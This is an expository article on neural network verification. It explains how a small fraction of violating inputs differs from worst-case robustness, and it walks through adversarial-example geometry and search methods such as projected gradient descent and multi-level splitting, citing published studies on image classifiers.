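# What a Small Fraction of Violating Inputs Does and Does Not Imply About Neural Network Safety

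## What does a violation fraction measure, and what does worst-case robustness require?

A neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the readings of a robot's distance sensors. The output might be a score for each possible label or steering command. Engineers adjust the network's internal weights until it gives good answers on a collection of examples, rather than writing the function's rule by hand. They then rely on the network to give good answers on other inputs.

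Safety questions are mostly about untested inputs, and running the network on one input shows only what happens on that input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this as the case for formal verification, which tries to prove statements about every input in a set. An engineer can put a limit on the share of the set where the network misbehaves, or show that it misbehaves nowhere in the set, which also shows that the share is zero. Showing only that the share is small leaves open whether the network misbehaves on any input, and how badly.

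### Regions, properties and violating inputs

The input region is the set of inputs being examined, such as all combinations of sensor values within given ranges, or all slightly altered versions of one image. The property is the rule that the output must satisfy for every input in the region, for instance that the label stays the same. A violating input is an input in the region whose output breaks that rule.

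In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) consider a small network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and must not produce a negative output. The input (1, 0) violates this property because it produces −5. To see how many other inputs violate it, they check a grid of inputs spaced 0.01 apart. Of the 10,201 grid points, 8,951 violate the property, which gives a violation fraction of 87.7%.

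On a grid the fraction is a matter of counting. In a continuous region it becomes a share of the volume, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the general form, which covers both. They describe the property by a function s(x) that is zero or positive exactly when x violates, and they add a probability distribution p over the region. The violation fraction is then the probability that a random input violates:

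F(p) = Pr[ s(x) ≥ 0 ], with x drawn from p.

Plain counting is the case where p gives every input the same weight. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) states that its counts assume this, and that a different distribution would require weighted counting.

Worst-case robustness has a different logical form:

for every x in the region, s(x) < 0.

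Worst-case robustness requires every input in a region to satisfy a property, regardless of how probable each input is. Verification programs usually check this by searching for an input that violates the property. If the program finds one, the network is not robust in that region; if it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

Probabilistic robustness lies between the two. It requires F(p) to be at most some tolerance ρ, or equivalently, a random input to satisfy the property with probability at least 1 − ρ. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a property under this name for settings without an adversary. Their version requires that when two inputs drawn at random from the network's real-world input distribution are close together, their outputs are also close with high probability. Later work mostly follows Webb and colleagues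 in considering random changes around one given input, which is the sense used here.

### An example with two very different answers

Suppose each of the n numbers in a reference input can change by up to e in either direction. The allowed inputs form an n-dimensional box with sides of length 2e. Suppose also that the network outputs the average of the n changes, which a single neuron with equal weights can compute, and that the property requires this average to be at most e/2.

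Violating inputs exist for every n. Set all the changes to e, and the average is e, twice the limit.

Now draw each change independently and uniformly between −e and e. With one coordinate, a quarter of the region violates. With two coordinates the fraction is 12.5%, with five about 2.5%, and with ten about 0.25%. These values come from the exact distribution of a sum of uniform random numbers. That formula gets unwieldy for large n, but an upper bound is easy to get. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it, applies to a sum S of independent random numbers, the i-th of which lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. The probability that S exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

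exp( −2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)² ).

Here S is the sum of the changes, and its expected value is zero. A violation requires S to exceed ne/2, so t = ne/2 and the numerator is n²e²/2. Each change has a range of 2e, so the denominator is 4ne². The quotient is n/8, so the violation fraction is at most exp(−n/8).

For n = 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, the bound is exp(−98), or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴³. The true fraction is even lower, since Hoeffding's inequality is often loose. At n = 5, for example, it gives a bound of 54%, while the exact answer is 2.5%.

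The fraction falls sharply as n grows because independent changes cancel. The average of n independent changes has a standard deviation of e/√(3n). For n = 5 this is about 0.26e, so the limit of e/2 is about two standard deviations from zero and random inputs occasionally exceed it. For n = 784 it is about 0.02e, so the limit is about 24 standard deviations from zero. The worst input still produces an output of e in both networks, so it exceeds the limit by the same amount.

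### The distribution is part of the claim

The figure of 10⁻⁴³ depends on the changes being independent, and in many physical settings they would not be. Suppose the 784 numbers are pixels and the disturbance is a drift in the camera's exposure, which brightens or darkens all of them by the same amount. The average change then equals that amount. If the amount is uniformly distributed between −e and e, it exceeds e/2 a quarter of the time, so the violation fraction is 25% for any n. A process that always sets every change to e would give 100%. The network, the region, the property and the set of violating inputs are identical in all three cases, and only p differs. The worst-case statement does not depend on p, so it is false in all three.

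*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a proposition relating probabilistic to worst-case robustness. For any set of permitted input distributions, a network's lowest probabilistic score across the set is at least its worst-case score and at most its score under any particular distribution in the set. If the set includes every distribution, the lowest probabilistic score equals the worst-case score. This is because if a violating input exists, a distribution that puts all its weight on that input has a violation fraction of 1, and if none exists, every distribution has a violation fraction of 0. Worst-case robustness therefore means a violation fraction of zero under every distribution, whereas a probabilistic claim concerns one chosen distribution.

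The same paper shows how much the choice of distribution matters for a real classifier. Wang and colleagues took a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and let every pixel value change by up to 16/255 of its range. On images it originally classified correctly, the network kept the right label for 97.21% of random changes drawn from a uniform distribution, 95.28% from a Gaussian and 95.13% from a Laplace, the usual textbook choices. Wang and colleagues then fitted a more flexible distribution, a mixture of seven Gaussians, to make errors as frequent as they could. The score fell to 76.29% under that mixture and to 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of deliberate searches for violating inputs.

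The agreement among the first three numbers shows only that three rather similar kinds of noise give similar results, not that the distribution hardly matters.

### A scale from the average to the maximum

So far an input either violates or does not. Often the output also has a size, such as the average change in the example or a classifier's loss (a number that grows as its answer gets worse), and one can ask how large it gets. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes a range of possible answers, from the average over random inputs to the true maximum, which is the largest value anywhere in the region. Between these is the worst value outside an ignored share ρ of the region. This is the smallest number u such that inputs with values above u make up at most a share ρ of the region. Values in the ignored share can exceed u by any amount. As ρ shrinks,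 u rises or stays the same.

For the average-change example with independent uniform changes, the scale looks like this. The limit is 0.50e.

| Quantity | n = 5 | n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0 |
| Worst output outside 5% of the region | 0.43e | 0.03e |
| Worst output outside 1% | 0.59e | 0.05e |
| Worst output outside one millionth | 0.93e | 0.10e |
| True maximum | e | e |

With five coordinates, the highest output that remains after excluding the worst share ρ of the region passes the limit somewhere between ρ = 5% and ρ = 1%, which is consistent with a violation fraction of 2.5%. In general, the violation fraction is at most ρ exactly when this remaining output is within the limit. With 784 coordinates, excluding the worst one millionth of the region leaves outputs no higher than a fifth of the limit, but the maximum over the whole region is ten times that level.

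At ρ = 0 the scale reaches the essential supremum, which may be lower than the true maximum because it ignores any set of probability zero, such as a single point in a box. Webb and colleagues equate a violation fraction of exactly zero with a successful formal verification, but note in their discussion the exception of violations confined to a set of probability zero. This exception disappears for a continuous network, a uniform distribution and a property like the one in the example, because any input that pushes the output over the limit has neighbours that do so too, and together they fill some volume. The argument requires a fraction of exactly zero, so it provides no guarantee even at 10⁻⁴³.

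As ρ approaches 1, the worst value outside the ignored share falls to the lowest value in the region, not to the average, as Robey and colleagues point out. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues connect the worst case and the average smoothly by raising the loss to a power q, averaging it over random changes, and taking the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the maximum counts. Rice and colleagues object to both ends, since the maximum can depend on regions of practically no volume while the average can obscure small regions that are far from negligible. Robey and colleagues answer that a value of q has no clear meaning as a degree of robustness. A ρ of 1% means that one has agreed to ignore 1% of the changes.

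Researchers who report a single number for many images, each with its own region, must also choose how to combine the violation fractions. Wang and colleagues average them. For classification, Robey and colleagues count the images whose own fraction exceeds ρ. These methods can give different results for two sets of 100 images that have the same average. If every image in the first set has a violation fraction of 5%, and in the second set five images fail under every change and the other 95 fail under none, the average is 5% in both sets. With ρ at 1%, the second method counts all 100 images in the first set but only five in the second.

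### Why researchers began to count

Worst-case robustness is a stronger statement than a small violation fraction, but it is nearly always false for networks of useful size, and learning only that it is false is not very informative. A verifier that finds a violation gives the same answer for a network with one bad input as for a network with millions. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) notes that such an answer leaves unclear whether a system breaks the property almost always or only in extremely rare edge cases. Some of the same researchers had introduced the violation rate in 2021, with a tool called ProVe, to distinguish these cases.

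In practice, people often needed to compare networks. Marzari and colleagues give choosing the safest model as one reason to count violating inputs. A yes-or-no verifier cannot rank the networks that fail, and 34 of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks failed one property they examined. Counting violations is harder than finding a single one, but it allows those networks to be ranked. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues had already used counts to compare small networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Networks trained by two methods meant to harden them against adversarial inputs came out less robust than ordinary ones. Baluta and colleagues also had a statistical reason to prefer counts. Because training is random, some violating inputs are to be expected, so it is more informative to ask whether there are enough of them to matter.

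Webb and colleagues consider a manufacturer deciding whether to deploy a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly never be perfect, and even if it were, it would probably be too large for anyone to prove it. Most applications tolerate some risk, so Webb and colleagues argue that it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below the tolerated level. The argument is good as long as the inputs are drawn at random and p is their actual distribution. They exempt situations with "an explicit and effective adversary", where the distance to the nearest violating input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

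## How can violating inputs be close to almost every image and still fill almost no volume?

In the example of the network that outputs an average, violating inputs are rare but not close to the reference input. With 784 coordinates, the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) from the reference input to the nearest violating input is 14 times the per-coordinate limit. A typical random change is only slightly longer, at about 16 times the limit. For image classifiers, violating inputs are both rare and close. A deliberate search usually finds a wrongly labelled image that a person can barely tell from the original, while random changes several times larger do not change the label. Below, the property is that a changed image keeps its correct label, and all distances are straight-line distances.

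### A flat boundary

Suppose the network labels an input x correctly, and the boundary between this label and another is flat near x, like a plane. Let e now be the distance from x to the plane. The shortest violating change moves x toward the plane at a right angle and has length e.

Any other change splits into a part in that perpendicular direction and a part parallel to the plane. The parallel part doesn't move the image any closer to the boundary, however long it is. The change crosses the boundary only if its perpendicular part points toward the boundary and is longer than e.

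A random change of length d has n components whose squares add up to d². All directions are equally likely, so each square averages d²/n, and the component perpendicular to the boundary is typically about d/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and √n is about 55. A random change therefore typically moves the image only about d/55 toward or away from the boundary, while a search can find a change of the same length that moves it the full d toward the boundary.

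Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turn this into a bound. If a point is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius d around x, with d at least e, the probability that it lies beyond the plane is at most

½ (1 − e²/d²)^(n/2).

The bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The plane cuts a cap off the ball. Let p be the point on the plane nearest to x. Any point in the cap lies at some height s beyond the plane and some distance w from the line through x and p. The point is inside the ball, so (e + s)² + w² is at most d². Its squared distance from p, s² + w², is therefore at most d² − e² − 2es, and so at most d² − e². The cap therefore fits inside half of a smaller ball, centred on p, with radius √(d² − e²). Volume in n dimensions grows as the n-th power of the radius, so the cap has at most ½ (√(d² − e²)/d)ⁿ times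 the volume of the original ball.

At d = 5e, the smaller ball has 98% of the original radius. In three dimensions this reduces the volume only slightly, and the bound is 47%. In 3,072 dimensions the 98% is raised to the power 3,072, and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At d = 10e, the radius is 99.5% of the original and the bound is about 10⁻⁷, roughly seven times the exact probability of a little over 10⁻⁸.

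The violating inputs in this picture fill the entire half of the space beyond the plane, rather than being scattered in tiny specks among good inputs. They fill almost none of the ball because nearly all of its volume lies close to its equator, the slice through x parallel to the plane, and the plane is just outside that layer. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the volume lies within a short distance of any set that contains at least half of it.

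The gap between the data and the boundary is essential. Sutton and colleagues study two classes of data that fill two half-balls of radius 1, with their flat faces facing each other and the boundary midway between them. If the gap has a fixed width, the probability that a random change moves a random data point across the boundary falls exponentially as the dimension n grows. If the half-balls touch, the probability does not fall to zero, because a typical point lies only about 1/√n from the flat face and the perpendicular part of a random change shrinks at the same rate. In high dimensions, a margin between data and boundary can be far too wide for noise to cross and still narrow enough for an attack, even though a margin is usually a good sign in a classifier.

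### Two thousand random changes per image

Sutton and colleagues tested this on real networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a separate small network on each. For every correctly labelled image, they computed the direction in which the network's loss rises fastest, tried 256 step lengths along it, and kept the shortest step that changed the label. They then applied 2,000 random changes to the image, drawn from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that step, and counted the image as affected if any of them changed its label.

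The attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. The table compares the flat-boundary bound with what happened to those images under noise. The measured figures are medians over nine of the two-class problems.

| Radius of noise ÷ length of attack | Bound for one draw | Bound for any of 2,000 draws | Images mislabelled at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 10⁻¹⁸⁹ | 0.17% |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.57% |
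| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 40.57% |

The general pattern matches what the geometry suggests. With noise from a ball five times the attack's size, more than 97% of the attackable images kept the right label in all 2,000 trials. But the measured figures are far above the bound in every row, by a factor of about 2,000 at ten times the attack's size and more than 10²² at five times, so the flat picture must be wrong in some way for these networks.

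The most likely source of the problem is e. Sutton and colleagues searched along a single direction for each image, so the length of their attack is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Their data show that the attack is sometimes longer than that distance. In the bird-against-cat problem, noise no longer than the attack changed the label of 0.26% of the attackable test images, which could not happen if the attack were the shortest path to the boundary.

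The bound is very sensitive to such an overshoot. Suppose the boundary is flat but lies at 60% of the attack's length. Noise at ten times the attack's length is then almost 17 times the true distance to the boundary, the chance of crossing rises to roughly 1 in 2,300 per draw, and 2,000 draws will more likely than not include a crossing. For noise at five times the attack's length to give the same chance, the boundary would have to be at 30% of the attack's length. So the last two measured figures would make sense if about two fifths of the attacks were at least 1.7 times too long and a few per cent were more than three times too long. Nobody has measured the true distances for these images, but overshoots of this size are not implausible for a search along one straight line.

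The boundary may also curve. In the aeroplane-against-automobile problem, the average attack has length 1.25. Noise ten times as long changes a typical pixel value by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we have no particular reason to expect the boundary to stay flat that far from the image.

The separate results for the nine problems fit this explanation fairly well. The bound depends only on n and the ratio d/e, so it is the same for all nine, yet the share of images affected at ten times the attack's length ranges from 6.40% to 45.08%. The share is between 6% and 7% in the three problems with the shortest attacks (average lengths of 0.37 to 0.67), and between 40% and 46% in the four with the longest (1.13 to 1.41). Dog against frog does not fit, because its attacks are fairly short (0.77) but its share is 42.81%. This pattern would be expected if boundaries are nearly flat close to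 the image and less so farther out, although the reason may instead be that longer attacks overshoot by more.

The network labelled even the affected images correctly in most trials with random noise. Sutton and colleagues show one cat that it mislabelled in 83 of 2,000 trials with noise ten times the length of the attack, and one aeroplane that it mislabelled in 4.

They also tested two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. These networks take 150,528 numbers as input. The attack succeeded on 94.2% of correctly labelled images for ResNet50 and 97.07% for VGG19, while noise at ten times the attack's length affected only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images. At five times or less, noise affected almost none. More dimensions did make noise less effective, as the bound implies, but the bound would be around 10⁻³²⁹ per draw. The bound explains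 why noise is so ineffective, but substituting an attack's length for e is not a sound way to calculate a real network's violation fraction.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Conversely, if a network makes errors on a measurable share of noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary must be close to that image.

This is easiest to see with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The perpendicular part of the noise is then also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. If the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy images, and μ is below one half, the distance to the boundary must be

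e = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. An error rate of 1% on the noisy images implies an error at distance 0.23 from the original image. In n dimensions, a typical noisy image lies σ√n from the original, which for CIFAR-10 is 5.54, more than 20 times as far as the error. In three dimensions, it would lie only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error, so that error would not seem surprisingly close.

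Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away very slowly. For the nearest error to be at distance 0.5, the error rate in the same noise has to fall to about 3 in 10 million. For a distance of 1, it has to fall to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is too low to confirm by sampling. Even then, the nearest error would be more than five times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the results were close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the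 nearest such error would be 0.246 away from the original photograph. The attack found one 0.189 away, and allowing any wrong label turned up an error only 0.024 away. Typical noisy copies were 31.4 away.

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through an original image, an error produced by adding noise to it, and an error produced by an attack. In the slices they describe, both errors lie in one connected region with a roughly straight edge. At least in those slices, adversarial inputs are the part of an ordinary error region nearest to the image.

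The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that does not need a flat boundary. Isoperimetric inequalities identify which shape of a given size has the least surface, or grows least when surrounded by a layer of fixed thickness. This one applies to sets that contain a given share μ of a Gaussian distribution. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a random noisy image to the set is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the set is everything beyond a plane. So for any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images have an error within about 0.23.

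That result applies to noisy images and doesn't guarantee errors near the original. Imagine a network that errs on exactly the images more than 5.71 from the original. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1 lie that far out. A typical noisy image is only about 0.17 from the errors, as the theorem requires, but the original has no error within 5.71. The evidence linking errors in noise to errors near the original therefore comes from the experiments. Ford and colleagues report one exception, a handwritten-digit classifier that became more robust to small worst-case changes, but no more accurate in noise, after its developers trained it on attacked images.

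### Spheres and cubes

Noise around one image is an artificial distribution. A more ambitious claim is that the error rate on natural images implies that most of them lie close to an error. Whether this is true depends on how the data are distributed, and mathematicians have proved it only for simple shapes.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran a gradient attack that could move only along the sphere, so every point it reached was a legitimate data point with a known correct label. The attack found errors at an average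 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points from that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its output depends on a weighted sum of squared coordinates (after a rotation), with one weight for each of the 500 dimensions. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside that range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because a random point is spread across many coordinates and the effects of the faulty weights cancel out. The same cancellation occurs in the network that outputs an average. But a point that lies mostly along one badly weighted axis gets the wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, using a normal approximation that may be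 inaccurate so far into the tail.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a bound for every classifier on the inner sphere. If the error rate is μ, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. With n = 500, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. The average distance is largest when the errors form a single cap around one pole, but even a cap with a small area has to reach almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. In their experiments, the trained networks came close to this limit.

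The bound does not rule out a network that makes no errors at all. When the simpler network was trained on unlimited data, all 500 of its weights ended up in the right range, and it had no violating inputs on the spheres.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, reach a stronger conclusion, which applies even to a classifier with no errors on its data. They consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and any classifier that divides the cube into regions, one for each label. The argument has three steps:

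1. Choose a label whose region takes up at most half of the cube. The other labels together then fill at least half.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, all but a share exp(−πr²)/(2πr) of the cube's volume lies within distance r of those other labels. An image can be safe from changes of length r only if it lies in the small remainder.
3. If the probability density of the class is nowhere higher than U, the probability that a random image of that class is safe is at most U times the volume of the remainder.

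So a random image from the class is either already mislabelled or within r of another label, with probability at least

1 − U exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, identify this as a misprint and correct it to π, in line with the proof.

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the probability of being safe at r = 2 is below 3 in 10 million. That is a small distance, since opposite corners of a cube with CIFAR-10's dimensions are 55 apart. The result holds for any shape of the regions and any training method, so adversarial inputs would be inevitable for such data.

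### Real images fill very little of the cube

An evenly spread class would consist almost entirely of images that look like static. Photographs of cats are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and most settings of the pixels do not show a cat. If a class occupies a volume v of the cube, its density must reach at least 1/v somewhere, so a tiny v makes U enormous and the guarantee vacuous. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this, and called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the measure of distance.

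Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out to measure how small these volumes are. They build on a 2023 proof by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. A class is localized if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

To test for localization, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around all the images in a class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the class varies. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at a resolution of 32 × 32 and about 0.05 at 96 × 96, where the input cube has side 1. The larger images have 27,648 dimensions, so their box has a volume of about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. Food photographs and AI-generated pictures gave similar results.

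These volumes are probably too small. The researchers had only 300 original images of each kind of seed, so they added flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies until they had at least 30,000, just enough to calculate a volume in that many dimensions. New photographs would presumably vary in ways that edited copies do not. But the underestimate hardly matters, because the theorem fails by such a wide margin. With the volume calculated for 32 × 32 seed images, the bound is not useful until an attack changes a typical pixel value by about half its range. The attacks in the same study typically needed changes of 0.001 to 0.01.

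Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for MNIST, a benchmark of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors far out in the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from the digits on average. An ordinary trained network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, so they could have been much farther from the digits than they were.

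With localization, the proof that adversarial inputs are inevitable therefore no longer applies. This does not prove that a robust classifier exists, because that also requires the classes to be well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. They instead ran experiments, training 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They used four architectures, each trained without a defence and with each of three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for a gradient attack to succeed on 90% of the correctly labelled images.

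Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed for a successful attack fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to sort by the program that made them. The trend also held for networks trained on attacked images.

"Easier" here means that a smaller change per pixel value is enough. An image at 400 × 400 has 39 times as many pixel values as one at 64 × 64, so the total length of the change can grow while the change per value shrinks. The total length did grow for the most robust networks, for example from 2.0 to 5.2 for food. For some undefended networks on the AI-generated pictures, the total length also fell.

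The measured factors of 6 to 23 lie between two simple cases. In the cube theorem with an evenly spread class, the distance r that makes nearly every image vulnerable does not depend on n, so the mean squared change would fall by the full factor of 39. In the other case, an image is enlarged by turning every pixel into a block of identical pixels. Shafahi and colleagues prove that this does not alter the best robustness any classifier can achieve, relative to the length of the image, so the mean squared change would not fall at all. Photographs fall between these cases because they contain some new detail at higher resolution, but much of it is redundant.

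The enlarged images also show that training is part of the problem. When Shafahi and colleagues trained ordinary networks on enlarged MNIST digits, the networks became much easier to attack, although the best achievable robustness had not changed. When they trained networks on attacked digits instead, doubling the width of the images doubled the length of the attack needed. The content of the images also matters. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 photographs (3,136 against 3,072), but the photographs were far easier to attack, whether or not the networks had been trained on attacked images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect in their experiments comes from high-dimensional geometry, from the data and from the way neural networks are built.

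## How does optimization find violating inputs that random sampling misses?

Random sampling draws each input independently, so even a million failures don't improve the next attempt. An optimizer uses the result for one input to choose the next. It relies on the score s(x), which is negative for good inputs and zero or positive for violating ones. For a classifier, s(x) is usually the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its score for the right one. Among correctly classified inputs, s(x) is closer to zero for those that are closer to being misclassified.

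### Projected gradient descent

A standard search of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. When each input number can change by up to e, it works like this:

1. Start from the reference input, or from a random point in the region.
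2. Run the network and compute the score.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which is how fast the score changes as each input number changes. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Move every input number by a small amount a in whichever direction raises the score.
5. Project back into the region. If any number has now changed by more than e, reset its change to e.
6. Repeat until the input violates the property or the steps run out, then perhaps start again from another random point.

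One round of this is

new change = clip( old change + a · sign(gradient), −e, e ).

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because each number has its own limit. If the score were linear, the best attack would push every number as far as its limit allows, even those that barely affect the score. When the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole change, the projection shrinks the change to the permitted length instead.

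Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, gives the slope for all the input numbers at once and takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

In the average-change example with 784 inputs, the score is the average change minus e/2. Its gradient with respect to each input is 1/784, so every sign is positive. A single step of size e sets all the changes to e, and the output is then e, which is twice the limit.

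Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method and gave much the same argument for it. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step changes the output by e·m·n. This grows with n even though no input changes by more than e, while the expected effect of random noise is zero. For a linear classifier, the step is exactly the worst change in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%.

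### What the slope is worth

Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 10⁻⁴² on the violation fraction in the 784-input example. A saddle-point approximation, which is much more accurate for sums of this kind, gives about 10⁻¹⁴¹. With ten inputs, the same approximation gives 0.27%, and the exact value is about 0.25%. The expected number of random draws needed to find a violation is one divided by the fraction, or about 10¹⁴¹ in the 784-input example.

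| Search, with 784 inputs | Approximate runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 10¹⁴¹ |
| Changing one input at a time and keeping what raises the output | 785 |
| One sign step, then a check | 3 |

The method in the middle row succeeds within seconds without gradients, so most of the advantage over random sampling comes from a score that rises gradually toward the violation. The gradient only removes the need to test each input separately.

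With such a slope, the size of the violating region hardly affects optimization. If the limit were 0.9e instead of 0.5e, the violation fraction would fall to about 10⁻⁶⁸¹, but the same sign step would still produce an output of e and break the property. Random sampling is competitive only when violations are common. With five inputs, the violation fraction is 2.5%, so random sampling finds a violation in 40 draws on average.

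Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces joined together. It found that an image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, contrary to the assumption in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, and that the network was significantly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one.

PGD can cope with this because it recomputes the gradient after every small step, so the score can dip along the way as long as it rises overall. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using the loss as the score. From random starting points, the loss climbed fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps. For five example images they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points each, and the final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. The end points were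 about as far apart as random points in the box, so there were many peaks of similar height, and nearly any start led to one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist, and their runs show only that gradient searches rarely reach any.

### Climbing without a gradient

PGD finds a violation but does not show how common violations are. Webb and colleagues estimate the fraction with adaptive multi-level splitting, which uses the score but never computes a gradient. Their version has these steps:

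1. Draw a large number of random inputs, for example 10,000, and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the others and refill the set with copies of the best tenth.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, cancelling any step that leaves the region or takes the score below the level. (For a distribution that isn't uniform, the rule for accepting steps also has to take account of how probable the new input is.)
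5. Set a new level that the best tenth of the moved inputs reach, and repeat until the level reaches zero, where violations begin.

The estimate is a product of conditional probabilities:

F(p) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K,

where P_k is the probability that a random input already above level k − 1 is also above level k. Each factor except the last is about one tenth, which 10,000 samples can measure well. The last factor is the share of samples that violate the property at the end.

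In the average-change example, the best tenth of random inputs have outputs above 0.026e, which is the first level. The next levels are about 0.048e and 0.064e, and the samples pass 0.5e after roughly 141 levels. The method works because a small random step raises the average about half the time, even though a fresh random input almost never has a high average. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per level, it takes about 1.4 billion runs of the network. This is feasible, though far more than a gradient attack needs. The method also gives an estimate of the fraction of violating inputs.

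Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that takes six numbers describing two cars' trajectories and predicts whether they will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had violations and the other 328 had none. Splitting found a violating input for all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of them and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328.

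The method was also run on image classifiers, the largest with about two million weights. Its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to work. For much rarer violations there was no independent check, although the estimates stabilized as the number of random steps increased.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues treated any estimate below exp(−250), about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. The violation probability of the averaging network with 784 inputs would fall below this floor, so the method would return zero even though a single sign step can find a violating input. A lower floor would fix this with modest extra computation, because each further factor of ten requires only one more level.

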